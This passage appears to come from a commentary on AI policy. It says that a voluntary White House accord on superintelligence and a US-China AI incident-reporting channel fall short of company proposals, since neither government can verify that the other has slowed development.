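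Governments have so far done less than either company proposes. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September, supports internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. The United States and China also agreed that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. The channel is worth having because it could help each government notice problems in the other country sooner. But it doesn't let either government check that the other has slowed down, and without that, each will find it hard to slow down for long.
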